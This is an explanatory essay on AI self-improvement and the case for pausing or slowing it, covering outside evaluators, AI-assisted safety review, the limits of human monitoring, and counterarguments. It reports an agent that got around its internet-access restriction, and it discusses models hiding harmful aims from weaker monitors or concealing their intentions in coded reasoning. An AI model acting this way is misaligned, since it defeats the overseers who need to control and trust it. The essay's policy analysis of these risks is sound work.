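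A pause in training slows the loop itself, though the lab may make up some of the time. Suppose training efficiency triples each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, and researchers keep working through a six-week delay. Their methods would be about 13% more efficient when the run started. A 54-day run would then take about six fewer days, recovering about six of the 42 days lost. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to security and alignment (making an AI's aims match what people intend), which should slow the loop further.

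OpenAI's late-September pause came after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. Amodei says that no incident led to Anthropic's delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if security and alignment haven't improved enough by January. Outsiders can see when a release is late, but they can't verify a company's claim that its chips aren't training a model.

Some calls for a slowdown come from inside the industry. Common Dreams reports that employees fear their newest models are already becoming too powerful to control. According to thezvi, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, wants development to stop until alignment and security are much better. Such a pause would slow every frontier lab, but nobody has agreed who should decide when alignment and security are good enough.

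### Who would check

Amodei proposes to address the problem of verification by placing outside evaluators inside each company, with nearly the same access as employees. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff this kind of access. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluator.

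Evaluators like these could check a waiting period, a pause or a generation time, because all three leave records on the company's computers. But Mother Jones points out that METR's access depends on company policy, which makes it much less independent than a bank examiner. This allowed Anthropic to cancel one of METR's planned checks and redact most of its best evidence.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should set its own pace. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. That doesn't make Amodei's proposals wrong, but it is a good reason for a public body to choose the evaluators and guarantee their access.

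Reliable checks could also make companies more willing to slow down. Anthropic has said it would slow or temporarily pause its work if its global competitors verifiably did the same, according to the Los Angeles Times. No company can rely on such an offer until someone can verify whether the others have slowed down.

### Using AI to respond faster

AI could also help people respond by speeding up safety research and oversight. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could do safety research too. Anthropic applies this idea on a small scale by letting safety researchers use a new model for 14 days before anyone uses it to develop its successor.

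Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them, because society's ability to understand and respond won't speed up as much as AI development. The earlier example of a research cycle with 60 days of thinking and 40 of waiting shows how this could happen. Suppose a safety review also takes 100 days, with 30 days of analysis that an AI could do and 70 days of people discussing the results and making decisions. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person would cut the research cycle to 46 days and the review to 73. Labs would then finish about 1.6 research cycles per review instead of one. Letting AI make the decisions too would shorten the review further, but then nobody would be checking the AI.

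AI is most useful for safety work when people can easily test the result. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, and engineers can test whether such repairs work. It is much harder to tell whether a model has the aims it appears to have. Ord warns that if a model doing alignment research had harmful aims, it could pass them on to every later AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that an attacker who took control of a lab's research agents could also influence future models.

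A lab could use an older model, which people have had more time to test, to watch a newer one, but a less capable model might miss what a more capable one was hiding. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace.

### Replaying fast events in slow motion

People could also record what a fast AI does and replay it at their own speed, but Hutter noted that they would fall further and further behind. If the AI thinks 50 times as fast as a person, someone who watched the replay nonstop for a year would only reach the eighth day of the recording.

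More reviewers could divide up the recordings, but it would take a very large number of them. An agent that runs all week at five times human speed does 840 hours of thinking, enough to occupy 21 people working 40 hours each. In August 2026, about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to therandomarchivist. At that rate, following all of them at human speed would take 630,000 people.

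Reviewers can avoid following everything by searching the records, checking a random sample, or having another AI pick out what looks suspicious. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators reconstructed what hundreds of agents had done, and METR and OpenAI published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. The reconstruction came far too late to stop that attack, but this kind of work helps people prevent later ones.

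It also requires records that people can understand. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that researchers currently read the reasoning that models write in plain English, but that models may be able to hide their intentions and future systems might communicate in code that people can't follow. Hutter suggests that fast minds could slow down to talk to people and give them information only as fast as people could absorb it. People would then depend on the AI to choose what to tell them.

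### The case against slowing down

If AI leads to better medicine and faster economic growth, delaying it would also harm people. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If AI would eventually produce a cure for a disease that kills a million people a year, and a 90-day wait delayed that cure by 90 days, about 250,000 more people would die. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that an explosion could bring AI's benefits much sooner, though it also urges governments to prepare for the dangers.

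In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. He worries that fear of self-improvement will lead to much broader rules that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous and hold back medicine. This is a reason to define the restricted activity narrowly, for example with a rule about when a new model may start work on its successor.

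A country that slows down alone may also lose its lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks the leading American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if Chinese labs didn't wait too. Amodei therefore wants talks with China as well as continued limits on its access to advanced chips. But a lead helps little if a rival can steal the model, and Lifland and colleagues think China probably could steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future. Delaying to improve security could protect more of the lead than the delay uses up.

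Rules could also concentrate power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan because Amodei doesn't explain what would restrain the officials who could shut models down. He also expects the largest labs to write the rules in their own favour. His objection applies most strongly to an agency that can block models at its discretion, and least to a fixed waiting period that is the same for everyone.

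A slowdown is also wasteful if people have no good use for the time. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He believes they can learn more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Nobody has shown that it would, and someone who expects alignment research to make little progress should value the extra time less.

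*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to avoid strategic disaster whatever path AI takes, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. These preparations would be useful under any of the forecasts and don't depend on rivals keeping an agreement. But they also take physical time, and the shortest forecasts may not leave enough.

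How much a waiting period slows progress depends on which forecast is right. If a round of improvement takes 180 days, Anthropic's 14-day wait reduces the number of rounds per year by only about 7%, even if all progress stops during the wait. If a round takes a week, the same wait removes two-thirds of them. A short wait therefore causes little delay unless progress becomes very fast, which is when people would most need the time. A 90-day wait is harder to justify in advance, because it could remove a third of the rounds even if each one still took 180 days.
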